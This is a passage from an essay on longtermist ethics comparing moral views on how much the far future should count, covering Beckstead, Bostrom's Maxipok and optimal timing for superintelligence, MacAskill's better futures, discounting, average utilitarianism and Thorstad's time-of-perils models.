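None of this tells us whether preventing catastrophe is better than improving the future in other ways. Beckstead argued in 2013 that Bostrom's reasoning leaves that question open. He restated it as follows:

1. The expected size of humanity's future influence is astronomically great.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. If so, what matters most is to maximise humanity's long-term potential.
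4. We can expect some of our actions to reduce existential risk by more than a ridiculously small amount.
5. If 3 and 4 are right, how good an action is depends mainly on its effect on existential risk.
6. So that effect is what mainly determines what it is best to do.

Beckstead did not dispute the first four steps but rejected the fifth. His reason relies on the idea of the world's development trajectory, a rough summary of how things go over time, including how rich and happy people are and what technologies they have. A good deed can help people in the short run, speed up development, or change the trajectory. Edison only sped up development by inventing the light bulb, because someone else would soon have invented it. The framers of the US Constitution changed the trajectory, because a different group could easily have written a different document, and theirs has been hard to alter since.

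Preventing extinction is an extreme trajectory change. Smaller ones might come from lasting shifts in values, social norms or political systems. Beckstead conceded that Bostrom had plausible arguments for ranking extinction prevention above speed and short-run benefits, but he found no argument for ranking it above these smaller changes. His fifth step should therefore be that an action's value depends mainly on how we expect it to change the trajectory.

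The break-even formula supports him. Suppose a reform makes every future year better by a fraction c. Its expected value is pcvT, while raising the probability of survival by Δp is worth ΔpvT. These are equal when c = Δp/p. With p near 1, a permanent 1% improvement is worth as much as one percentage point of survival, and as much as arriving 10 million years sooner. A longer future makes speed relatively less important, but it multiplies the value of survival and quality by the same factor. So a foundation can't decide which of those two to fund by estimating the number of future lives.

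Beckstead granted that preventing extinction would be far better than making the future a millionth better. But a donor has to compare specific projects, including their chances of success. A project certain to make the whole future a millionth better is worth ten times as much as one with a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing extinction. The donor needs to know how much progress her money would buy on each problem, and how much others are already spending on it.

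### Broad and targeted strategies

Beckstead thought that this correction favoured broader strategies. A targeted strategy deals with a specific threat, such as an asteroid on course for the Earth. A broad strategy improves education, science or political institutions and relies on the effects to spread. We can list the main threats to survival and plan against them, but we can rarely predict which small changes will last. One of his examples is the life of Jesus, whose consequences nobody could have foreseen. Our plans should depend less on predictions we are worse at making, so he favoured improving people's general ability to look after the future.

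He didn't claim to have settled the matter. Targeted plans often have many speculative steps, and people working on them may have little idea whether they are making progress. Broad plans depend on assumptions about how ordinary good deeds affect later centuries, and the size of those effects is extremely hard to estimate.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a stronger case for ordinary good works in GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future* (2014). He argued that people who took clear opportunities to do something useful, such as the developers of the steam engine, have a better record than people who acted on theories about the distant future, even when we judge them by their effect on that future. He also doubted that valuing the far future enormously should lead to different actions from merely valuing it highly, since either way one has to compare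 speculative efforts with tangible ones.

The historical comparison is weaker than it looks. We remember the inventions that turned out well, and we have few deliberate attempts to shape the distant future to compare them with, because hardly anyone tried until recently. Steam power also led to climate changes that its developers did not foresee.

### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom replied to Beckstead in an email that Beckstead printed with his essay. He warned that weakening a principle can always make it more likely to be true, until it amounts only to "do what is best" and is useless. He added that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, because getting permanently stuck in a very poor state is one. He also pointed out that Maxipok, his rule of maximising the probability of avoiding catastrophe, allows both direct and indirect means, so funding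 schools could be the best way to follow it.

Bostrom then said the concept is most useful if likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If many intermediate futures are about equally likely, we need a more complicated calculation. He gave two reasons to expect a sharp division. A species either dies out or it doesn't, and many civilisations that are good enough might eventually approach the best path on their own.

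Karnofsky thought the definition of existential risk was already too broad. It covers anything that stops humanity far short of its potential, which presumably includes long-lasting economic and technological stagnation. The maxim "minimise existential risk" could therefore justify almost any contribution to human empowerment and would give no special support to work on pandemics or AI. Brian Tomasik agreed in a comment that the maxim is nearly trivial if "existential risk" just means bad futures. If the term meant only extinction, he would reject the maxim, because he saw more scope for changing how the future goes than for changing whether humanity survives.

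Bostrom's wording partly answers this complaint, since the loss has to be permanent and drastic. Building a road reduces existential risk only if it makes permanent stagnation less likely. But nobody knows how much less likely a road makes it, so the maxim alone can't help a government choose between a road and an asteroid telescope.

### The case against Maxipok

William MacAskill and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, have developed Beckstead's objection into a case for what they call better futures. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) approximates the expected value of the future as S × F. S is the probability that we survive, and F, or flourishing, is how good we should expect the future to be if we do, as a fraction of the best we could feasibly achieve.

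He illustrates this with S at 80% and F at 10%, which are close to his own views. The expected value is then 8% of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making the future as good as possible if we survive would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

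In general, the ratio of the gain from flourishing to the gain from survival is S(1 − F)/((1 − S)F), which is greater than 1 whenever S is greater than F. Someone who thinks we will probably survive but fall far short of our potential should therefore see more room for improvement in flourishing, while someone who thinks any surviving civilisation will do nearly as well as possible should see more in survival. If S is 80% and F is 90%, the gain from flourishing is less than half the gain from survival.

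MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, add that a world that needs rescuing is probably badly run. Suppose our world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10%. But if we learn that our work has averted a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we are in the badly run world, and we should expect F to be 1.9%. On these figures, raising the probability of survival is worth about a fifth as much as it seemed. MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge that other correlations might go the opposite way. For example, if computing power turns out to be unexpectedly productive, AI could be more dangerous and the best futures could also be better.

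MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against Maxipok in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They imagine a world in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of causing extinction. A strong world government would remove that risk but would make the future permanently 5% worse by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. The expected value of the future is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 without the government and 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 with it. Following Maxipok would mean choosing the government, even though it is the worse option. The government would be worth having only if it made the future less than 1% worse.

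One could defend Maxipok by claiming that such intermediate losses hardly ever occur. MacAskill and Assadi use the name Dichotomy for the view that futures cluster near zero value or near some very high value, and that nothing we do can move them outside those clusters. They consider three arguments for it.

The first is Bostrom's suggestion that decent civilisations converge on the best one. They answer that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments.

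The second argument is that value has an upper limit, which most surviving civilisations come close to. The limit would have to be low enough for most futures to reach, yet well above what we have now. A limit to how bad things can get also seems implausible. If only goodness has a limit, futures can still differ greatly in how much suffering they contain.

The third argument is that the best use of resources is so much better than nearly all others that any other future is almost worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. They reply that different groups may divide up space, and if half of them put their resources to the best use, the future will have about half of its possible value. They also suggest that the coming century could make values and institutions permanent, for instance if AGI systems enforce a constitution or if each group can defend the star systems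 it settles first.

One forum reader of a summary, *Against Maxipok*, pointed out that Maxipok is a rule of thumb, as Bostrom had said, so a single case in which it gives the wrong answer doesn't refute it. A critic would have to show that some other rule gives better answers more often. The same reader proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most mistakes that could become permanent would reduce the future's value by more than 90% and therefore count as existential catastrophes. The world government that reduces it by only 5% would then be a rare exception.

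Another reader questioned the argument about dividing up space. If a vast number of groups each take a share, their differences will average out, and nobody today could change the average much. Surviving until the division would then still matter most. A third reader observed that survival is easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do anything that would end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent.

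This difficulty affects what a funder can do. The Forethought writers suggest preventing small groups from using AI to seize power, requiring governments to periodically renew major treaties on digital rights and space resources, and temporarily banning claims on extraterrestrial resources. Most of these need legislation or international agreement, whereas a single foundation can pay for a stockpile of protective equipment. MacAskill regards doubts about what such work can achieve as the strongest argument against his position, so he claims only that flourishing deserves roughly the same priority as survival. He and Trammell also warn that a new field can take years to produce results, which makes the work less attractive if AGI will arrive within about three years.

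## Which moral views let the numbers count

The comparisons between speed, survival and quality were based on the assumption that the value of future lives can be added together. Many people reject this. Some think someone who would have been happy but never exists has lost nothing, some give later lives less weight, and some think what we owe each other depends on more than the total value of lives.

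### People who exist anyway

On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad only because of what it does to the people it kills, so the number of people who could live in the far future doesn't matter. When Bostrom applied this view to his argument in 2003, he estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, or 240 billion years of life. He thought this was in the same range as the harm done by poverty, hunger and disease. Lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million would then be worth 240,000 years of life, as much as saving 6,000 people with 40 years left each. Whether to fund that or vaccines depends on what each costs.

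Bostrom then argued that the stakes might be astronomical after all. Some people now alive could live to share in the settlement of space if medicine could halt ageing, or if machines more intelligent than people sped up research. Technological forecasts have a poor record, so he thought it would be overconfident to give this a probability below about 1%. If a survivor could enjoy a billion years of experience, a 1% chance of surviving gives an expected 10 million years, or 250,000 times the 40 years she would otherwise expect.

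This assumes that extra years and resources keep making a person better off. Bostrom conceded that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than people with far less money, but thought future technology might offer better ways to turn resources into wellbeing, such as expanding our mental capacities. Even then, the total is limited by how much good existing people can enjoy. A 1% chance of a billion years for each of six billion people comes to an expected 6 × 10¹⁶ years of life, whereas Bostrom's higher estimate for the supercluster was 10³⁸ lives every century.

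The two kinds of utilitarian would also spend their money differently. A total utilitarian doesn't mind who settles space, but a person-affecting utilitarian needs people now alive to survive until it is settled. She therefore has to weigh their risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Bostrom concluded that she should emphasize speed more than the total utilitarian does. She has no reason to accept a delay of 10 million years to raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point, because everyone she cares about would die during the wait.

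### When existing people should want superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applied the person-affecting view to the development of AI far more capable than people. He assumed that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligent AI led to medicine that kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Suppose that launching such an AI has a probability x of killing everyone at once. Compared with never launching it, this raises life expectancy when

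(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

A person who would accept a 97% risk if the only alternative were never to launch might still prefer to wait for a safer system. Bostrom's next model therefore looks for the best date. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death now (1/40), m₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. His formula for the best date implies that people should launch once the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

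(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. Someone who starts with a 50% risk should wait about nine years. If the risk halves every year, the threshold is about 3%, and reaching it takes four years. If the risk falls by 1% a year, the threshold is 69%, which is above the starting risk, so there is no point in waiting. Long waits are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace.

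The best launch date changes with several of the assumptions. Treatments for ageing that didn't depend on superintelligence would make waiting less harmful. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as prioritarians do, favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait. Someone who thinks a life is complete at about seventy should prefer a later launch. Bostrom rejects that idea and suggests it seems plausible only because old age now brings illness and loneliness.

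He also expects safety work to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. In many versions of the model, the best plan is therefore to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But a badly designed pause could shift the work to less careful developers or become a permanent ban. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

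Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Another problem is that the simple model adds up years of life without regard to who gets them. Bostrom notes that x can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and give everyone else 1,400 years would then count as an improvement, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Someone who thinks that outcomes must be good or bad for particular people is unlikely to accept that, since nearly everyone would have a decisive complaint. Bostrom considers that each extra year may add less value than the one before, but putting his main figure for this into the simple model only lowers the acceptable fraction of deaths from 97% to about 93%.

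*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out the interests of people who don't yet exist. Bostrom says in a preface to the forum version that finding the best date overall would mean considering other important factors. A reply in the discussion of the paper describes the person-affecting view as a possible component of a more plausible, complex view. Someone who gives both perspectives some weight can't take either the 19% threshold or the 10-million-year delay as her answer.

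### Discounting later lives

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that his conclusion could hold even with some discounting of future goods, but he didn't say how much. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life n years from now counts for 1/1.01ⁿ as much as a life today. After 10,000 years, this factor is about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The 10³⁸ lives that the supercluster could support in a century would then together count for about six millionths of one present life.

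At a lower rate of 0.1% a year, the same 10³⁸ lives would still count for about 5 × 10³³ present lives after 10,000 years. But nobody could fill the supercluster that soon, because its centre is roughly 50 million light years away and nothing travels faster than light. After 50 million years, 10³⁸ lives would count for at least one present life only if the discount rate were below about two parts in a million per year. Bostrom's remark is therefore correct only for extremely low rates, or for rates that fall towards zero over time.

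Discounting also weakens the case for putting safety before speed. Suppose a settlement would produce the same value every year forever. At a discount rate of 1%, postponing it by a year loses about 1% of its present value, which is about as much as one extra percentage point of survival probability adds when survival is already likely. The longest delay worth accepting for that extra point is then one year instead of 10 million.

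Whether these results matter depends on the reason for discounting. One reason to discount a future benefit is that people might not be around to enjoy it, but that probability belongs in the estimate of how many people there will be. The moral question is whether a life that will certainly exist counts for less because it comes later. Utilitarians usually say it doesn't, although Bostrom suspected they might have to compromise if our actions can affect infinitely many people.

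A constant discount rate has implications that are hard to accept. A Roman who discounted at 1% a year 2,000 years ago should have preferred saving one contemporary to saving 400 million people today. Floris quotes a gentler interpretation by the philosopher Joseph Heath, on which "the present value of future welfare is less than its eventual value", so people today count fully now that they are here. That doesn't help much with the example, since the Roman had to decide using the present value.

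### When the value of lives doesn't add up

On an additive view, the value of a world is the sum of the values of the lives in it, each assessed separately. Total utilitarianism is additive, and so is critical-level utilitarianism, on which a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above a fixed level. Average utilitarianism is not additive, because it ranks worlds by the average wellbeing of everyone in them.

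In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) illustrate the difference with a world of 10 billion people who each have a wellbeing of 1. We can either raise everyone to 2 or create n extra people with a wellbeing of 1.5. A total utilitarian prefers the extra people if n is above about 6.7 billion. An average utilitarian prefers to raise the existing people however large n is, because adding people at 1.5 can never bring the average up to 2. It seems to follow that an average utilitarian need not give weight to the size of the future.

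But Tarsney and Thomas point out that the world also contains a background population, made up of everyone who exists whatever we choose. Suppose that it has Z members with an average wellbeing of z, and that our choice adds X people with an average of x. The overall average changes by

X(x − z)/(X + Z).

If Z is far larger than X, the denominator is almost the same for every option. An average utilitarian then ranks the options by X(x − z), the number of people multiplied by how far their wellbeing is above the background average. A critical-level utilitarian who set the critical level at z would rank them the same way. If we add to the example a background of 10²⁰ creatures with a wellbeing of 0, an average utilitarian, like a total utilitarian, favors creating the extra people once there are more than about 6.7 billion of them.

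Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for other views. Variable-value views, on which extra lives add less value as the population grows, also approach a critical-level view. Several egalitarian views approach prioritarianism, which is additive.

These results matter in practice only if the background population is very large. About 10¹¹ humans have lived so far. On conservative assumptions, Tarsney and Thomas estimate that 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, and 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates over the past 500 million years. When they weight mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, so that a mouse counts for less than a person, they still get the equivalent of about 2 × 10¹³ humans, thousands of times the present population.

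To see how this affects priorities, they compare the value of two benefits to an average utilitarian. One is avoiding a catastrophe that would prevent 10¹⁷ good future lives, and the other is raising the wellbeing of 10 billion people now alive by half. With no background population, avoiding the catastrophe is worth only twice as much as raising wellbeing. With a background population of 10¹³ at a wellbeing of 0, it is worth about 4,000 times as much, and with 10²⁰, about 40 million times as much.

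The size of the background population also limits the ratio. If the background has 10²⁰ members and the future could hold 10³⁸ lives, the ratio is about 40 billion on the same assumptions about wellbeing. It would be almost as high if the future could hold only 10²² lives. An average utilitarian can therefore have a strong reason to protect the future, but that reason gets little stronger when the estimate of future lives rises from large to astronomical.

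The result also requires future people to be better off than the background average, since otherwise adding them makes the world worse. The average welfare of wild animals is probably close to zero or slightly below it, so this condition is easy to meet if wild animals make up most of the background population. If that population is mostly flourishing alien civilisations, an average utilitarian might have to regard human extinction as an improvement.

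She could try to avoid this by ignoring everyone her actions can't affect, including all past animals. Tarsney and Thomas answer that she would then no longer be trying to make the world as a whole better. Two people with the same theory and the same information could also work against each other, because each would be averaging over a different part of history. Most choices also hardly affect how many wild animals live over the next century, or how well they live, so those animals would still form a large background population.

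Not every non-additive view comes closer to an additive one as the background population grows. Geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person a constant fraction of the weight given to the person just below. With a large enough background population, adding excellent lives can make the world worse simply because many slightly better lives already exist. Tarsney and Thomas think this counts against the view.

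Tarsney and Thomas also leave open how people with non-additive views should treat risk. They compare a world with a catastrophe to one without it, but a funder can usually change the probability of catastrophe only slightly. If an average utilitarian maximises the expected average, the large ratios still apply to such choices, but there are reasons to doubt that she should maximise it.

### Better lives for whoever comes later

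Beckstead tried to avoid most of this debate by asking only about the quality of future lives. He began with the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a community that can either conserve its resources or use them up. Using them up makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries afterwards. Nearly everyone thinks the community has a reason to conserve.

The case is awkward for a person-affecting view, because the choice also changes who meets whom and when they have children. The people who live in the depleted world would never have existed if the community had conserved. As long as their lives are worth living, depletion isn't worse for any of them. Bostrom draws this conclusion in a footnote to his 2003 article, saying that on a person-affecting view our effects on which future people exist give us no general moral reason to act. Beckstead thinks this is very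 strange and that anyone who holds such a view needs to explain why conservation is still important.

He then asks how much more important conservation would be if it affected 100 times as many people. The natural answer is 100 times. He generalises this as the Principle of Scale, which holds that, other things being equal, making life better for N people in some position is N times as good as doing so for one. If the expected number of future people is enormous and we can improve their lives, doing so will far outweigh any short-term benefit. This argument does not assume that creating extra happy people is good.

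Some people with variable-value views dispute the principle because they think that helping a person matters less when many others already exist. Beckstead admits that he has no argument that the principle still holds for very large numbers. He says only that he can find no good reason for it to fail there, apart from disliking its implications.

His conclusion is also narrower than Bostrom's. It supports making the future better if humanity survives, but not preventing extinction. A donor who accepts the Principle of Scale and sees no value in extra lives has a strong reason to fund work on lasting institutions. Her reasons to fund a shelter that would let humanity recover from a disaster would be the people it would save and how well their descendants would live, not how many descendants there would be.

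### What a duty-based view owes the future

Floris starts from duties and rights, which Beckstead's argument leaves aside. He imagines a choice between protecting people who will live in 2,000 years from the worst effects of climate change and using the same resources for trivial benefits now. He thinks choosing the trivial benefits wrongs those future people, even if a later generation repairs the damage, because it ignores a claim they have on us today.

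In his view, people who don't exist yet can have such claims if they are sufficiently likely to exist, which makes them "expected persons." They can have these claims even though our choices affect who they will be. Following the philosopher Rahul Kumar, he argues that we owe the duty to whoever turns out to be in that position, and we don't need to know who that is. This also gives us a reason to conserve in Parfit's case.

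Floris also argues that expected persons have weaker claims than we do. He holds that we value them only because we value actual persons, and that something valuable for the sake of another thing is less valuable than that thing. When equally weighty interests conflict, people alive now should therefore come first. If the resources that could prevent climate damage could instead feed people who are starving today, and the interests are equally weighty, we should feed them. A serious future interest can still outweigh a trivial present one. Floris concludes that the far future is a key moral priority but not the most important one.

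This conclusion depends on how the claims combine. Suppose an expected person's claim has a thousandth of the weight of a present person's. If claims add up, 10¹⁶ expected people still count for as much as 10¹³ present ones, and the future dominates. To keep his moderate conclusion, Floris needs a limit on adding up claims, and he doesn't argue for one. The rights he mentions, such as those to a sustainable environment and sufficient resources, concern how well future people live. They don't include a right to be brought into existence, so his view gives less support to preventing extinction than to preventing lasting damage.

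Limited aggregation would supply the missing limit by letting us add up claims only if each is serious enough to compare with the strongest claim on the other side, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. Emma Curran objects to longtermism on these lines in *Longtermism and Aggregation* (2025). If a project lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million, it improves each possible future person's prospects by at most that much. A child in a malarial region may have a far stronger claim to a bednet.

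If we judge claims by each person's own chances and never add very small claims together, we should save one identified person rather than remove a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of a billion people, which would save about 1,000 of them. Many ordinary safety rules work by removing small risks from large numbers of people, so anyone who judges claims this way has to reject those rules too or explain why they are different. Even on this view, there is still reason to prevent a catastrophe that is likely within the lifetimes of people now alive, because each of them would have a substantial claim.

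### Neglect, alienation and extreme measures

Elizabeth Hupfer, in *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, worries about the combined effect of many decisions. Giving one grant to asteroid detection instead of bednets may do no serious harm, but if funders make the same choice every time, resources will move steadily away from people in need today, particularly in poorer countries. She compares this with a law that doesn't mention a minority but gradually diverts resources from it to its neighbours. After ten years the minority is much worse off, and Hupfer thinks we could reasonably say that the law has seriously harmed it.

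Longtermists could answer by forbidding serious harm to people alive now. Hupfer thinks this ban is either too strong or too weak. If it is absolute, it rules out repeatedly putting the future first, which undermines longtermism. If high enough stakes can override it, a future of trillions of people always will.

The best reply to Hupfer's objection is that each further dollar spent on reducing a risk usually achieves less than the last, so a sensible funder would return to bednets at some point. The larger the future, the later that point comes. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for a future of 10¹⁴ lives, bednets become the better choice once spending on AI safety is 4,000 times less effective than it is now, which is conceivable. For a future of 10²⁴ lives, it would have to be 40 trillion times less effective. The objection is most serious for people who rely on the largest estimates,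 and they would need a separate commitment to people alive now, such as a fixed share of the budget.

In *Authenticity, Meaning, and Alienation*, Stefan Riedener objects that we have a reason to care less about people in the far future than about our contemporaries, because caring equally about both would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. Someone who treated her friends and work mainly as means to a distant future would be alienated from much of what makes her life her own.

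This is a good reason for people to keep part of their lives free from such calculations. It has less force for a foundation or a ministry, which has no friendships to protect and already asks its staff to be impartial with its money. The objection may also apply too widely, because many people feel as detached from poor strangers abroad as from people in the distant future, and few philosophers think this removes the duty to help those strangers.

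Émile Torres, a former longtermist, warned in *Against Longtermism* (2021) that people who take the numbers literally could come to justify extreme measures. In the earlier choice between vaccines and reducing extinction risk, a one-in-a-million fall in that risk was worth up to 10 billion expected lives, more than the number of people alive. Someone who maximised expected value without limits, and believed that a war or a system of total surveillance would reduce the risk by that much, would have an argument for it almost regardless of the harm it did.

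Many longtermists accept moral constraints against this kind of action, and Greaves and MacAskill limit their argument about what we ought to do to decisions where no serious constraint applies. A utilitarian can add that people who believe violence will save the future are usually wrong about its effects. That is a sensible caution, but it doesn't rule out violence in principle. A constraint that can be overridden when the stakes are high enough doesn't either, since the stakes in these arguments are always high. Only a constraint that holds regardless of the numbers fully answers Torres. It would forbid a government from starting a war to reduce a speculative risk, but it wouldn't affect a foundation's choice between vaccines and safety research, because both are permissible.

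The table gives each view's verdict on how much the size of the far future should count in a choice.

| Moral view | Verdict | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Dominant | Survival and a better future |
| Person-affecting, with no chance that people now alive will share in settlement | Irrelevant | Preventing extinction for the sake of people now alive, as one cause among others |
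| Person-affecting, with some chance that they will | Dominant, if extra years keep adding value | A balance of speed and safety |
| Constant discounting at 1% a year | Irrelevant | The next few centuries |
| Average utilitarianism with no background population | Important among others | Present wellbeing and survival, on a similar scale |
| Average utilitarianism with a large background near zero | Dominant, up to a ceiling | Survival, if future lives are good |
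| Principle of Scale, with no value in extra lives | Dominant | Better lives for whoever exists |
| Weaker rights for expected persons (Floris) | Important among others | Serious future interests over trivial present ones |
| Limited aggregation, judged by each person's chances | Irrelevant | People with a large individual stake |
| Reasons to care less about distant people (Riedener) | Important among others | Room for present projects and relationships |
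| Total utilitarian values with absolute constraints | Dominant among permissible acts | The best option that violates no constraint |

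## How much a present action can change the total

Someone whose moral view allows the far future to outweigh the present still has to estimate how much her money would change it. If there will be 10²⁴ future lives, the main estimate Greaves and MacAskill used, $100 spent on asteroid detection, pandemic preparedness or AI safety saves at least ten million times as many lives as $100 spent on bednets. The philosopher David Thorstad replies that preventing one catastrophe gains little if another is likely to follow. Who is right depends mainly on how dangerous later centuries will be.

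### Where the figures come from

Greaves and MacAskill start with the probability that a danger will end humanity this century. They estimate how much of that probability a given sum of money would remove, and multiply the reduction by the number of future lives.

| Danger | Probability of catastrophe this century | Share removed | Cost | Fall in probability per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroids | 1 in 15 billion | 5% | $1.2 billion | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
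| Pandemics | 1 in 22,000 | 1% | $250 billion | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Advanced AI | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | $1 billion | 10⁻¹² |

The asteroid estimate starts with a one-in-150-million chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across will hit the Earth in the next 100 years. Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would let people reduce that chance by a twentieth. On the main estimate, NASA's earlier Spaceguard Survey, which had cost $71 million by 2012, saved about 500 million expected lives per $100, roughly 1,700 times as many as further searching would.

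The pandemic estimate uses work by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, whose three methods put the risk of extinction between 1 in 600,000 and 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill dropped the method with the highest results, which they considered flawed, and took the geometric mean of the other two. According to the Global Priorities Institute, the $250 billion would strengthen healthcare systems in general and lower the probability of extinction by about 1 in 2.2 million. A programme aimed at the worst pandemics might reduce the risk more and cost less.

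The AI estimate is mostly judgement. Experts tended to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1% to 10%, and Greaves and MacAskill used 0.1% to be cautious. They also made their own estimate that $1 billion would prevent one such catastrophe in a hundred. That estimate applies to a time when only one major foundation made this work a key focus, spending under $30 million a year on it. Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its output on the best long-term projects.

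Multiplying by 10²⁴ makes sense only if a civilisation that escapes one danger can expect to last. Greaves and MacAskill argue that it can, using the idea of a persistent state, a condition the world will probably stay in for an extremely long time once it gets there. Extinction is the clearest example. They think humanity's continued existence is another, and so is a world controlled by an AI, which could copy itself indefinitely and never die of old age. If we can make the world more likely to enter a good persistent state instead of a bad one, the effect won't fade.

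### If the danger never passes

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad addresses people who think both that existential risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Ord, for example, put the risk by 2100 at one in six. In a simple model, the first belief doesn't support the second, though it seems natural that it should.

Suppose that each century of human life has the value v, that humanity has a probability r of going extinct in every century, and that extinction ends all value. Let W be the expected value of the future. With probability 1 − r, humanity survives this century, gains v and then faces the same prospect again, so

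W = (1 − r)(v + W), which gives W = v(1 − r)/r.

Surviving this century is therefore worth v + W, or v/r. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the probability of survival by fr. Its value is

fr × v/r = fv.

The gain from cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on the level of risk. When r is higher, there is more risk to remove, but the future that survivors can expect is shorter in the same proportion. At 20% risk per century, surviving this century is worth 5v. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, a gain of 0.02 × 5v = 0.1v. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only v, the value of one more century.

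If we measure the cut in risk in percentage points instead, it is worth less the higher we think the risk per century is. At 10% risk per century, humanity can expect about 1,000 more years if it survives this one, so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth about 10 years of delay, compared with 10 million years for a billion-year future.

With ten billion lives per century, a tenth of a century's value (0.1v) is still a billion lives, and any government able to buy that for a few billion dollars should do so. But under the model, there is no longer a reason to put tiny reductions in risk before everything else. Lowering this century's risk by one part in a trillion gains a hundredth of a life, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more.

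He then relaxes the assumptions. Later centuries may be worth more than this one because more people will be alive, or because they will live better. If a century's value grows in proportion to the time that has passed, the same one-tenth cut at 20% risk is worth 0.5v. If it grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5v. Cubic growth, which might describe a civilisation sending ships in every direction from now on, raises this to about 60v. With a risk of 0.2% per century, cubic growth would make the cut worth 75 million v. Rapid growth therefore raises the value of the cut much more if humanity is already fairly safe.

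Our actions might also make later centuries safer. If the risk starts at 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth only five-ninths of v. Permanently cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45v, but it is hard to think of an institution founded today that could achieve that.

### Whether there is a time of perils

The result is very different if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that civilisations on many worlds invent the means to destroy themselves, and that some learn to limit those powers while others perish. According to the time of perils hypothesis, humanity is at this stage now, and existential risk will fall to a very low level if we survive the next few centuries.

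Suppose that risk is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.01% in every century after that. If humanity survives both, it can expect to last about 10,000 more centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds two percentage points to our chance of reaching the next century, and we have an 80% chance of surviving that one. The gain is about 0.02 × 0.8 × 10,000v = 160v, or 1,600 times the gain when risk stays at 20%. The table gives the value of the same cut under other assumptions.

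| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only for a weekend, she should spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts for a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

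History is some evidence that today's danger is unusual. Our species has existed for over 200,000 years, and if it had faced a 20% risk of extinction in each of those 2,000 centuries, its chance of surviving them all would have been about 10⁻¹⁹⁴. (Anyone who looks back will find that their ancestors survived, so the record is weaker evidence than this suggests.) A pessimist therefore already believes that risk has risen sharply, presumably because of technology. But we can't tell from the record whether it will fall again, and if powerful technology is the cause, more powerful technology could raise it further.

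Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, and Ord suggests that it could grow out of its adolescence by acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds little detail in these ideas and tries to supply some. If all countries acted as one, a government that now looks after 5% of the world's population would consider the safety of twenty times as many people. For China or India, the increase would be only about sixfold. But risk would have to fall by a factor of 2,000 to get from 20% to 0.01%. Thorstad's calculation leaves out some of the effect of unity, because some of the danger comes from rivalry. Two countries racing to build a weapon might both stop if they trusted each other, even if neither began to care about more people.

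The Kuznets curve in the growth models described earlier gives a more precise reason why risk might fall, which is that richer societies spend more on safety. One objection is that technology drives risk more than consumption does. Thorstad also argues that safety research can be dangerous. A method of deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it, and Ord and others think developing such a method would be more dangerous than going without it. Safety is also a global public good, so each country has a reason to let others pay. These objections make a fall in risk less certain, but they don't show that it is unlikely.

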